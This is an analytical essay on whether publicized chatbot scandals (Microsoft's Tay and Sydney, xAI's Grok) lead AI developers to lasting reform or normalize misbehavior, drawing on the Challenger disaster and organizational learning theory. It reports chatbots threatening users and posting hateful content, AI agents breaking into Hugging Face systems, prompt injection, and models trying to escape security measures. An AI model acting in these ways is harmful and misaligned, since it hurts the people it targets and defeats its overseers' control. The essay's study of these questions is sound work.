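# Do Publicized Chatbot Scandals Correct AI Developers or Accustom People to Misbehavior?

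## What a corrective shock and an inoculation would each look like

Since late 2022, technology companies have released chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to carry on a written conversation. Some of these chatbots have misbehaved publicly. In February 2023, Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine, and within days early users published conversations in which the chatbot, which also used the name Sydney, threatened them. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts and changed Grok's instructions.

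Nobody has directly traced a death, an injury or a large loss to either case. Such scandals may push companies and governments to change before anything worse happens. If instead a quick repair follows and the news moves on, people may learn that a misbehaving AI system is a nuisance that goes away by itself. A *corrective shock* is a scandal of this kind that causes lasting change in how companies build, test and release AI systems or in how governments regulate them. *Inoculation* occurs when harmless scandals weaken the response to later, more serious ones. This meaning differs from the psychologist William McGuire's theory that exposure to weak arguments helps people resist persuasion, and from the technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which elicits a bad trait from a language model during training so that the trait appears less often afterwards.

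Stated loosely, either idea fits almost any history. Editing a few lines of a chatbot's instructions could count as a correction, and a company could be said to have escaped consequences simply because it is still in business. Telling the two ideas apart requires clear definitions and outcomes to measure.

### Episodes, and the trouble with "harmless"

An *episode* is a widely reported case of a chatbot misbehaving with no death, injury or large loss directly traced to it. The definition requires wide reporting because a failure that only engineers see cannot embarrass a company or alarm a legislator. Calling an episode "harmless" means only that no casualties or large losses are on record, and someone targeted by Grok's antisemitic posts could fairly reject the word. Such posts hurt their targets and may embolden readers who already agree with them, but neither effect appears in hospital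 records or insurance claims. Some harm may also be real without being traceable to one conversation.

The line is still worth drawing there, because deaths and large losses lead to inquests, lawsuits and insurers' investigations whether or not the public is paying attention. A chatbot that insults people leads to far fewer of these, so any change that follows has to come mostly from embarrassment, foresight or political pressure. Most of the dispute is about whether those are strong enough.

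### Patches and structural changes

A *patch* is a quick change that stops the visible behavior, such as an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message), a new filter or a limit on use. A *structural change* is a change in training, testing, release authority, staffing or legal duty that outlasts the episode. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives two good examples of what a structural change might be. One is a safety team that reports outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping the product and has the power to halt a release, which those managers cannot override. The other is staged releases with enforceable criteria for pulling a system back.

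Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organizations learn, drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. The education site Infed's profile *Chris Argyris* quotes their 1978 definitions. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects an error and keeps its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it corrects the error in a way that changes its underlying norms, policies and objectives. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) illustrates single-loop learning with a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room falls below 68 degrees. A double-loop thermostat would question the order to keep the room at 68.

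Suppose a chatbot insults its users and the developer adds a filter for insults. This is single-loop learning, because the launch schedule, the tests that missed the problem and the person who approved the release all stay the same. If the developer asks why its process allowed the release, and changes who has the authority to stop the next one, its response is closer to double-loop learning.

The two distinctions don't line up perfectly. A company could retrain its model from scratch so that it never praises Hitler again. That would be a structural change, because it alters training and lasts, but it could leave every assumption about speed and testing untouched. Single-loop learning also isn't a failure. Argyris thought most learning in organizations is of this type because organizations design their controls to get the job done within existing policy, and a developer whose chatbot is abusing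 people should stop the abuse first. A patch in the first week is therefore evidence against a corrective shock only if no deeper change has followed a year later.

Argyris also had an explanation for why organizations so often stop at the first loop. Errors are fairly easy to correct when nobody has to question the original objectives or the competence and loyalty of the staff. Once "someone or some department is going to get in trouble", they become much harder even to identify. A public scandal gets someone in trouble almost by definition. The Infed profile quotes a later summary by Amy Edmondson and Bertrand Moingeon, who describe double-loop learning as all but impossible in situations where much is at stake, which are the situations that most need it. (The same profile cautions that Argyris or his associates did the vast bulk of the research behind these models.)

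In one of Argyris's cases, the top managers of a large newspaper treated one another as rivals, and most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. Argyris doubted it but helped them get both. A year later certain errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden by the new system. A patch such as a filter on a chatbot could likewise remove the output that everyone noticed and leave in place whatever produced it.

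Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, describe the same habit in organizations that use AI systems. These organizations often record the lesson of an incident as another prohibition, such as "add a guardrail" or "do not do that again". Li and Zhao treat accumulating guardrails as a symptom that the organization has not updated its understanding of the problem. By their test, if the factors the organization already tracks can explain the failure, adjusting a threshold may be enough. Otherwise, its understanding is missing something that another prohibition will not supply. Li and Zhao propose this as a diagnosis for others to test and do not claim to have measured how common the habit is.

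### Normalization of deviance

The inoculation hypothesis gets much of its plausibility from the Challenger disaster. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decisions behind the launch, and her 1996 book popularized the phrase *normalization of deviance*, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The phrase describes how an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed.

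The O-rings show the process step by step. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The damage did not come up in the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 the NASA center in charge of the boosters accepted that the joint could bend open under pressure and leave the backup ring useless, so the failure of one ring could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a fail-safe design, but headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch, and managers at NASA and Thiokol went on treating the joint as though it had a working backup.

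In February 1984, a flight came back with erosion on two primary O-rings. The entry in the tracking system reads "Remedial action-none required". Thiokol had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches. Relying on that 0.005-inch margin, NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It asked for a review of the seals that April and got the final response in August 1985. The first nine flights had produced one case of erosion or leakage in the joints between booster segments, but over half of the later missions produced at least one. The Commission found that NASA and Thiokol responded to each confirmation of damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

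In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan explains why capable engineers did this by pointing to the pattern in which the evidence arrived. Some signals were mixed, as when a clean flight after a damaged one convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Eventually the signals became routine, and engineers came to see a repeating anomaly as the shuttle working as predicted. Each safe return reinforced the belief that it was safe to fly, and each decision to launch set a precedent for the next. NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but under schedule and budget pressure it could not find time to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. A chatbot scandal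 with no casualties is much more like these ambiguous problems, which included the O-ring damage, than like a cracked fuel duct.

Vaughan rejects the common retelling of the story as one about individuals growing numb. "This was not individuals getting used to something," she says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. "This was organizationally supported." The distinction matters for chatbots because the inoculation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a developer comes to treat embarrassing failures as a normal part of business, and NASA is a precedent for it. The second is that newspaper readers, users and politicians lose interest or stop being shocked. Vaughan's study focuses on decisions inside an organization and covers little about the public, so the second claim needs separate evidence.

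Chatbot scandals are also more visible to outsiders than NASA's problem was, which favors correction. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's layers of review obscured the seriousness of the problem. Senior officials depended on the project engineers for their analysis, and the safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority. When a chatbot praises Hitler on a social network, outsiders can read the posts themselves, though they usually can't see why it happened.

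Some writers on AI already apply Vaughan's idea to cases without a public scandal. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read and obey. He asked whether anyone would care about this weakness without headline-grabbing harm, and he quoted the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who sees companies dropping human oversight because "it worked last time". Both men describe a pattern they think they see, but neither counts cases. Episodes like Sydney are an intermediate case for Willison's question because they made headlines without recorded harm.

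### Five things to measure

Each hypothesis makes predictions about what happens in the months and years after an episode.

| Measure | Prediction if episodes correct | Prediction if episodes inoculate |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the fix | A patch, then changes in training, testing, release authority, staffing or law | A patch, after which the developer treats the matter as closed |
| Recurrence at the same developer | Similar failures become rarer or milder | Similar failures return, and the repair becomes routine |
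| Cost borne by the developer | Lost customers, fines or delays large enough to alter plans | Small, brief costs that shrink with each new episode |
| Persistence of public attention | Interest lasts until a rule, inquiry or purchasing decision takes it up | Interest collapses within days, and later peaks are lower |
| Response to the next incident | Faster and stronger than before | Slower and weaker than the severity of the incident warrants |

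The signs in the first four rows (a shallow fix, a repeat failure, a trivial cost and a short news cycle) show that an episode failed to correct anything, but not that it did damage. It might have left everyone as alert or inattentive as before. Inoculation is the stronger claim that people respond to a serious incident *less* than they would have if the earlier, harmless one had never happened. Only the fifth measure bears on that directly, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the earlier episode. The nearest substitutes are sequences of incidents of similar severity and experiments on how people react to near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but by chance did not.

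The depth of a change is easy to overrate, because a company can announce a change without making it. After the Challenger disaster, the Presidential Commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over every safety body in NASA. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and was funded by the activities it oversaw. For an AI developer, the equivalent questions are who can stop a release and who pays that person. Depth can also be underrated, since a company may rebuild its testing without announcing it.

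Checking whether a problem recurs requires a long period of observation. Two shuttle flights in October and November 1984 had no O-ring damage. The next flight, in January 1985, had damage at two joints between booster segments, and heat had reached one of the backup rings. Anyone judging the repair at the end of 1984 would have called it a success. The number of chatbot users also changes, often enormously, so a raw count of embarrassing outputs is not very informative unless it is compared with the amount of use.

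Up to a point, a larger penalty surely leads to more correction. But Argyris's work suggests that if the penalty falls on particular people or departments, they have a reason to hide the next error. A penalty that falls on the company as a whole and gives people a reason to disclose errors might teach more than a larger one that ends in a firing.

Fading attention is ambiguous by itself. People would hope to see it after a real repair, but it is also the usual explanation of why reforms decay, as concern wanes and old routines return. Vaughan describes that explanation but doesn't rely on it, because nobody can know how much of NASA's backsliding it accounts for. Budget cuts, the schedule of the International Space Station and a run of successful missions all helped to undo the changes made after Challenger, including the increase in safety staff. She also warns that hindsight after a second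 disaster hides the accidents that the reforms did prevent, a caution that applies to every row of the table.

Different groups may respond differently to the next incident. A developer's engineers might learn a great deal from an episode that leaves its users less concerned about misbehavior. A rival company might tighten its own tests while the company at fault does nothing. Legislators might pass a law about chatbots and pay less attention to AI systems that do other things. Correction and inoculation can even occur in the same organization, with one contributing to the other. NASA changed so much after the 1986 Challenger accident that its staff came to think of it as a different agency. In 2003, when investigators of the Columbia accident were already reporting failures similar to those behind Challenger, many of the staff still believed that the two accidents had nothing in common.

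## The arguments for correction and for inoculation

NASA drew lessons from every shuttle flight, but for years it drew the wrong one about the O-rings. Anyone who expects chatbot scandals to make AI safer has to explain why AI companies would learn better than NASA did. The most developed explanation comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and supplied the language model behind Bing's chatbot.

### Learning from systems in use

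Under what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, the company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches how each one behaves in use and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains the reasoning. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The document came out within days of the reports about Sydney. Users were posting the chatbot's threats on February 16, 2023, and TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023), an analysis of OpenAI's plans, is dated February 27.

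The reasoning is that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a company needs experience to plan well, and it gets that experience by putting systems to use. If it kept its work private until it had something very powerful, it would get one chance to handle that system properly. If it releases weaker versions along the way, it makes its mistakes early, and governments have time to write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Sydney was nearly an ideal failure by this standard, because it alarmed many people without any recorded casualties.

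The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guesses that Sydney helped to produce the OpenAI statement it discusses. He suggests that Bing's threats gave OpenAI a publicity problem over safety, and that safety researchers chose that moment to approach the company with ideas such as independent testing. He calls this "total guesswork", but if he is right, the episode counts as a small correction.

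His main objection is that, by its own reasoning, OpenAI should wait between releases. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. A failure can improve the next system only if someone has time to study it first. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce its next model, GPT-4, within a few months.

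Alexander also gave the best defense of the faster schedule. Safety researchers learn more from strong systems than from weak ones, so a company ahead of less careful rivals might do better to keep its lead now and use it to slow down later, when the systems are dangerous. He doubted this would work, because rivals had caught up with OpenAI within months of its advances and the researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems.

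OpenAI later made the argument more generally in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two pictures of progress. If powerful AI arrives in one jump, developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the company released the model in stages and so was already practicing iterative deployment. If he is right, OpenAI was both cautious and iterative with GPT-2, and it did not have to release quickly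 in order to learn.

The clearest example of the process working comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work alone on a task for a very long time. The company gave it to a limited group inside OpenAI, saw failures that its tests had missed and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action and restored limited access. This is the company's own account. It supports the claim that developers learn from use, but not that they learn from scandal, because the company found these failures while watching its own staff use the model. Commenting on the same events in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same distinction as Argyris's two loops. He accepted that iteration can work if the developer uses it to find the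 underlying problem, but wrote that a developer that keeps patching the marginal issue is "sitting on a time bomb".

Also in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agents. OpenAI's leaders continued to defend iterative deployment. At an event in November, chief executive Sam Altman called it the only known way to make the technology safe, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that the company had once debated keeping its systems away from the real world until they were finished, and he called that the most frightening alternative possible. At the same event, Altman called the agents' break-ins lessons in a learning process, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays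 The New York Times.

Yet OpenAI had already begun to change the argument. In September, Altman explained that AI companies had written their older safety policies when the main worry was what would happen after they released a finished model, and that more capable and autonomous models had changed that, as Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reports. An essay that OpenAI published on November 30 proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In 2023 the company expected to learn what safeguards it needed by releasing systems, but it now wants some of the proof beforehand. This change limits what anyone can learn from chatbot scandals, because they happen after release and reveal little about what a model may do while its developer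 is still training and testing it.

A policy of learning from small failures also requires people to tolerate them. In October 2026, Altman said that the world has to accept some "bad things" from AI but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). NASA's managers set a similar limit for O-ring erosion and kept loosening it, but a developer could avoid that mistake by fixing its limits in advance. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 document that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it did not specify what would count as a shift. Alexander compared this to an oil company that promises to act once climate change starts to be a real threat. There may never be a single day when everyone can see that the threat has become real.

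### Whether care grows with the danger

A company might be careless with a rude chatbot and careful with a system that could kill people. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* defends this possibility. It was published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major world problems, and its author disclosed that a brother had worked for OpenAI. The author judged that Bing's chatbot could be mean and cruel but was not very dangerous, since anything harmful it revealed was easy to find online. The article compares the chatbot's launch to that of Assassin's Creed Unity, a 2014 video game famous for its bugs. It argues that companies have stronger reasons to be careful as their products become more dangerous, so their conduct with a harmless product is weak evidence of how they would handle a deadly one.

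On this view, the shallow response to Sydney was roughly proportionate. People don't need a chatbot scandal to learn caution, and a weak response to one does not weaken the response to something worse. This is the best general argument against inoculation because it explains why people who shrug at one incident might still react strongly to another.

The argument assumes that a developer knows how dangerous its system is, and the author recognized that this may not be true. In the same post, the author cited Bing as evidence that competing companies may release systems before they are ready, whether or not the systems are dangerous, and found this especially worrying if someone could build a dangerous system without realizing it. The author thought such an accident was unlikely to lead to a large catastrophe but worth taking seriously.

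The events of 2026 fit both the argument and the caveat. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Brockman said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Both men had an interest in saying so, as California's attorney general had just sued the company over the incident when Brockman spoke. If their account is accurate, a more serious failure produced a much larger response than chatbot scandals usually do. But the incident had surprised Altman, and incentives alone had not been enough to make the company move the engineers before it happened.

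Some people who accept that harmless failures change little still expect a worse one to bring about correction. Alexander calls this the "Fire Alarm Argument". According to this argument, everyone laughed when Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail users, but one day a stronger system will do something really frightening, perhaps kill a few people with a drone, and then governments and rival companies will cooperate. It would be better for this to happen five years before extremely dangerous systems arrive than five months before, so some people conclude that developers should hurry now. Alexander is skeptical because the plan works only if companies start behaving responsibly when the stakes rise and governments respond sensibly to the crisis.

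### Why a harmless failure may persuade nobody

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, thinks that people normally laugh off a failure like Sydney. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often say they will worry once there has been a warning shot, such as an AI system that deceives someone but fails to do real harm. Branwen replies that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If the event had caused serious harm, people would call it a disaster, and otherwise the only facts are some strange behavior and a repair. From these, one person concludes that the system nearly did harm, while another concludes that engineers fixed a trivial bug and that the worriers imagine a mind where there is none. People who wait for a warning shot are therefore waiting for any event that happens to convince them.

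Early failures will also look ridiculous, because weak systems will commit them. Adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill a parent, because nearly all children grow up to be moral. The same story is chilling to parents whose child might not. AI developers have no record of earlier generations to rely on. Branwen says that people laughed at Sydney's threats because the chatbot could not carry them out. Then the patches and the jokes made it familiar, and people set its words to music. When later language models, trained on text that included Sydney's conversations, slipped into similar personas, people reacted with indifference. People could then cite each episode as another case in which nothing terrible had happened, much as some cite the Cold War's near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

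Branwen describes online reactions but doesn't measure them. The point about definitions is also weaker than it seems, because people can agree in advance on what would alarm them. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, attempts this. It proposes cases in which a model very clearly acts to defeat security measures in a way that only an escape attempt would explain, and it rejects more benign-looking versions as inadequate. The post does not claim that developers are likely to catch a model trying to escape. But a person who has written such a list has committed to a conclusion before the event, so the circularity Branwen describes no longer applies to them. A chatbot that threatens people it cannot reach would probably not be on the list.

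Someone who privately finds a failure alarming may still do nothing about it. To explain why, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety research, begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had eight groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that filled with smoke. Five of the groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person tried to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried, and everyone else looked calm for the same reason.

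Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone hears it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and can leave without looking foolish. He expected no similar signal that AGI was approaching, because every sign of it would be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence.

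Yudkowsky was writing about when AGI would arrive, so applying his argument to Sydney extends it. A widely reported scandal also differs from smoke in a closed room, because millions of people see it and know that others have seen it. But they share only the knowledge that the chatbot said something shocking. They can still disagree about whether it matters, and a reader who sees everyone else joking is in much the same position as the student with the two actors.

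A reader of the essay suggested that people might be trained to respond to a somewhat arbitrary signal about AI, since they leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. Developers and regulators could decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of failure. It may be hard to get experts to commit themselves. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

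*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* treats preparation as the central issue. It describes how the first computer that could talk convinced its author immediately, but only after years spent working out what such a machine would mean. It says several other warning shots have already been wasted because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. If so, inoculation is not inevitable, and an episode's effect depends on how people have prepared for it. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that the old expectation of no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, partly because AI systems have turned out to be strong at some tasks and weak at others. It also suggests that almost no one is preparing for ambiguous warnings.

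Yudkowsky's prediction has not fully held up. In September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, all backed a call from the head of the rival company Anthropic to moderate the pace of AI development, according to Mediafax. When the leaders of competing laboratories say this publicly, others risk less by agreeing. But their statements came after the break-ins by AI agents, and three years of chatbot scandals had produced nothing similar. Yudkowsky had also allowed that the signs might become blatant enough near the end to make alarm respectable.

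### How governments responded to a real disaster

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether a deadly warning would be enough, and thought it might not be. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, to push governments toward sensible policies on biological risks, as practice for AI. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research had few defenders and often depended on public money, so governments could have restricted it at little economic cost. By 2022 no global ban was close, and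 he judged that the campaign had achieved approximately nothing.

Soares argued that AI would be much harder to restrict, because enormous commercial interests favor rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He saw some merit in the hope that sympathetic advisers would be more senior by the time of an AI crisis, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. The argument applies even more strongly to a chatbot scandal, because governments that would not restrict a small field of research after a pandemic are unlikely to restrict a large industry over a few threatening messages.

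Readers of the post gave some good answers. One listed cases in which governments had acted strongly: the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before 2000, the American program to secure former Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. Another pointed out that COVID is a single example and that a government can be incompetent at one task and good at a harder one. A reader who had worked on British pandemic policy had found it easy to influence. Others noted that activists expect a major law to take six to ten years, so a verdict in 2022 was premature.

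A defender of Soares replied that governments would have to handle AI better than they had handled any of those problems. The September 11 attacks killed thousands of people, so they show only that governments react to casualties, not that they react to harmless failures. The year 2000 problem is a closer match to chatbot scandals, because governments and companies acted before anything had gone badly wrong. But engineers agreed on what would fail and knew the date. Legislators responding to a chatbot scandal have no such date, and experts disagree about what the scandal means.

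Soares's evidence is about governments. Another reader suggested that a warning could lead the AI companies to slow down or concentrate on safety without any new law, and the defender said that Soares put more hope in companies than in governments. In 2022 a prediction market gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate looks low after OpenAI reassigned engineers in 2026, but the event behind the reassignment was a break-in, not an embarrassing conversation.

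### Counting only the harmless outcome

Complacency can grow without any scandal. In the essay that Willison quoted, Rehberger says companies are dropping human oversight because they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

A good record is evidence of reliability, which is why employers stop checking every piece of a new employee's work after a few good months. But a record built up when nobody was attacking is weak evidence of what will happen when somebody does. Willison asks whether anyone will care before a damaging attack, which assumes that such an attack would change minds. So he too doubts only that minor failures correct anything.

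Rehberger's confusion is a mistake about probability, and an example with invented numbers shows how large it can become. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An anomaly, such as a burst of threats, is three times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Once an anomaly has happened, it passes without serious harm 80% of the time in a dangerous system and 99% of the time in a safe one. The system then produces an anomaly, and no serious harm follows.

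Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. For a harmless anomaly, the ratio is 3 × 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 2.42. The new odds are 0.269, so the careful observer's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous roughly doubles, from 10% to about 21%.

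A second observer ignores the anomaly and notices only that nothing bad happened. This observer's ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, so the odds fall to 0.090 and the probability to about 8%. If four more independent episodes follow, the two observers' estimates end up far apart, even though both saw the same events.

| Harmless episodes so far | Belief that the system is dangerous, counting the anomaly and its outcome | Belief counting only the outcome |
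|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 7% |
| 3 | 61% | 6% |
| 4 | 79% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 4% |

The second observer can be right. With these outcome figures, a harmless anomaly should make an observer more alarmed only if anomalies are more than about 1.24 times as likely in dangerous systems as in safe ones (0.99 ÷ 0.80). 80,000 Hours treated Bing's behavior as an ordinary software bug, which implies a ratio close to 1, and someone who believes that can reasonably feel slightly reassured. Branwen evidently believes the ratio is much higher. Much of the argument about Sydney depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

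The table also assumes that the episodes are independent, which real ones are not. Five scandals may come from a single flaw in training, or from one developer's habit of launching too early. If all five have exactly the same cause and each was bound to follow from it, the later four add no evidence, and a careful observer should stay at about 21%. Heavy use weakens the evidence further, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will eventually say something appalling whether it is dangerous or not. Months without an anomaly are also evidence. If a dangerous system has a 30% chance of an anomaly in a given month and a safe one has a 10% chance, a month without one should lower a 10% belief that the system is dangerous to about 8%.

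The harmless outcome may carry no information. The figures of 80% and 99% make sense only for a system that had an opportunity to do serious harm. Sydney had no means of killing anyone, so its threats would have come to nothing whether or not it was dangerous in some deeper sense. In such a case, the careful observer should ignore the outcome and use only the ratio of 3, which gives 25%. The second observer should have stayed at 10%.

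Above all, the calculation is about the system that failed, while the people arguing over Sydney mostly care about its successors. A stronger model has had different training and may be able to run programs or spend money, so a weak system's harmless failure is little evidence about it in either direction. Neither the 4% figure nor the 90% figure is a good guide to the next model. OpenAI concedes the general point when it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The failure is better evidence about the developer because, unless the company changes something, the same people and launch schedule that let the first failure through will determine when the next model comes out.

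## Microsoft's two episodes: Tay and Sydney

Microsoft is a fair test of whether that happens, since it had two of the best-known chatbot failures. They came almost seven years apart, and the division that runs the Bing search engine worked on both chatbots. If the company learned a lasting lesson from the first scandal, the second should have been milder, or at least different in kind.

### Tay, March 2016

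Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Its research arm and its Bing unit launched it together, according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The two teams wrote Tay to sound like a young American woman and expected its conversation to improve as people talked to it. Its website told visitors that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some users fed it racist and sexist remarks, often by telling it to repeat them, and within hours it was producing its own. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

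On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He still described a coordinated attack, but he called the failure to prepare for it a critical oversight and took full responsibility.

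Lee's post is the best record of what Microsoft thought it had learned. The team had filtered Tay's output, studied how varied groups of users interacted with it, and tried to break it. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users. Lee therefore treated Tay as a sound design with one vulnerability. The team was working on that vulnerability, and Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Lee wrote that to do AI right, "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums", though with great caution. He did not propose longer private testing for the next chatbot.

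This is close to pure single-loop learning, because Microsoft corrected the error but kept its policy of finding errors by releasing the product. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during testing on March 30, less than a week after taking it offline. Tay posted about drugs before the company removed it again.

Tay's successor, Zo, came out in December 2016 and steered away from politics and religion. But in 2017 it told a reporter that the Quran was very violent. Microsoft kept it running until 2019.

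### What Microsoft built after Tay

Over the next six years, Microsoft went beyond adding filters. It formed an internal AI ethics committee, Aether, in 2017 and published six AI principles in 2018. In 2019 it opened an Office of Responsible AI to write rules for the whole company. In 2022 it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which requires product teams to assess a system's likely harms. By the definition used here, these changes are structural, since they altered how the company tests and approves its systems and outlasted the scandal by years.

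It is harder to establish how much Tay influenced Microsoft's AI rules. Chief executive Satya Nadella has said that Tay greatly influenced the company's approach to AI, and recalled writing to the team at the time to encourage them to keep going. Argyris would have approved, because employees who expect support have less reason to hide the next error. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) also reports Microsoft's claim that past lessons had shaped its AI principles. But the company had other reasons to act. In 2018, for example, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's, misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Tay probably helped those inside Microsoft who already wanted such rules, but no public evidence shows that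 the rules depended on it.

Microsoft also learned from Tay to expect malicious strangers who would try to corrupt a well-behaved chatbot. Its next scandal involved Sydney, which could become hostile to people who had done little or nothing to provoke it.

### A complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a chatbot called Sidney. Gupta had told it that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. The chatbot became rude, and when Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen. "You are alone and powerless," it wrote. "You are irrelevant and doomed." The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reproduces the exchange.

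The complaint confused the support staff who received it, according to Matsakis. Almost nobody else noticed until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a designer at the data company Nomic, found the thread. Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, judged that the chatbot had shown all the same misbehavior as the one then in the headlines. (Microsoft has since closed the forum, though an archived copy of the thread survives.)

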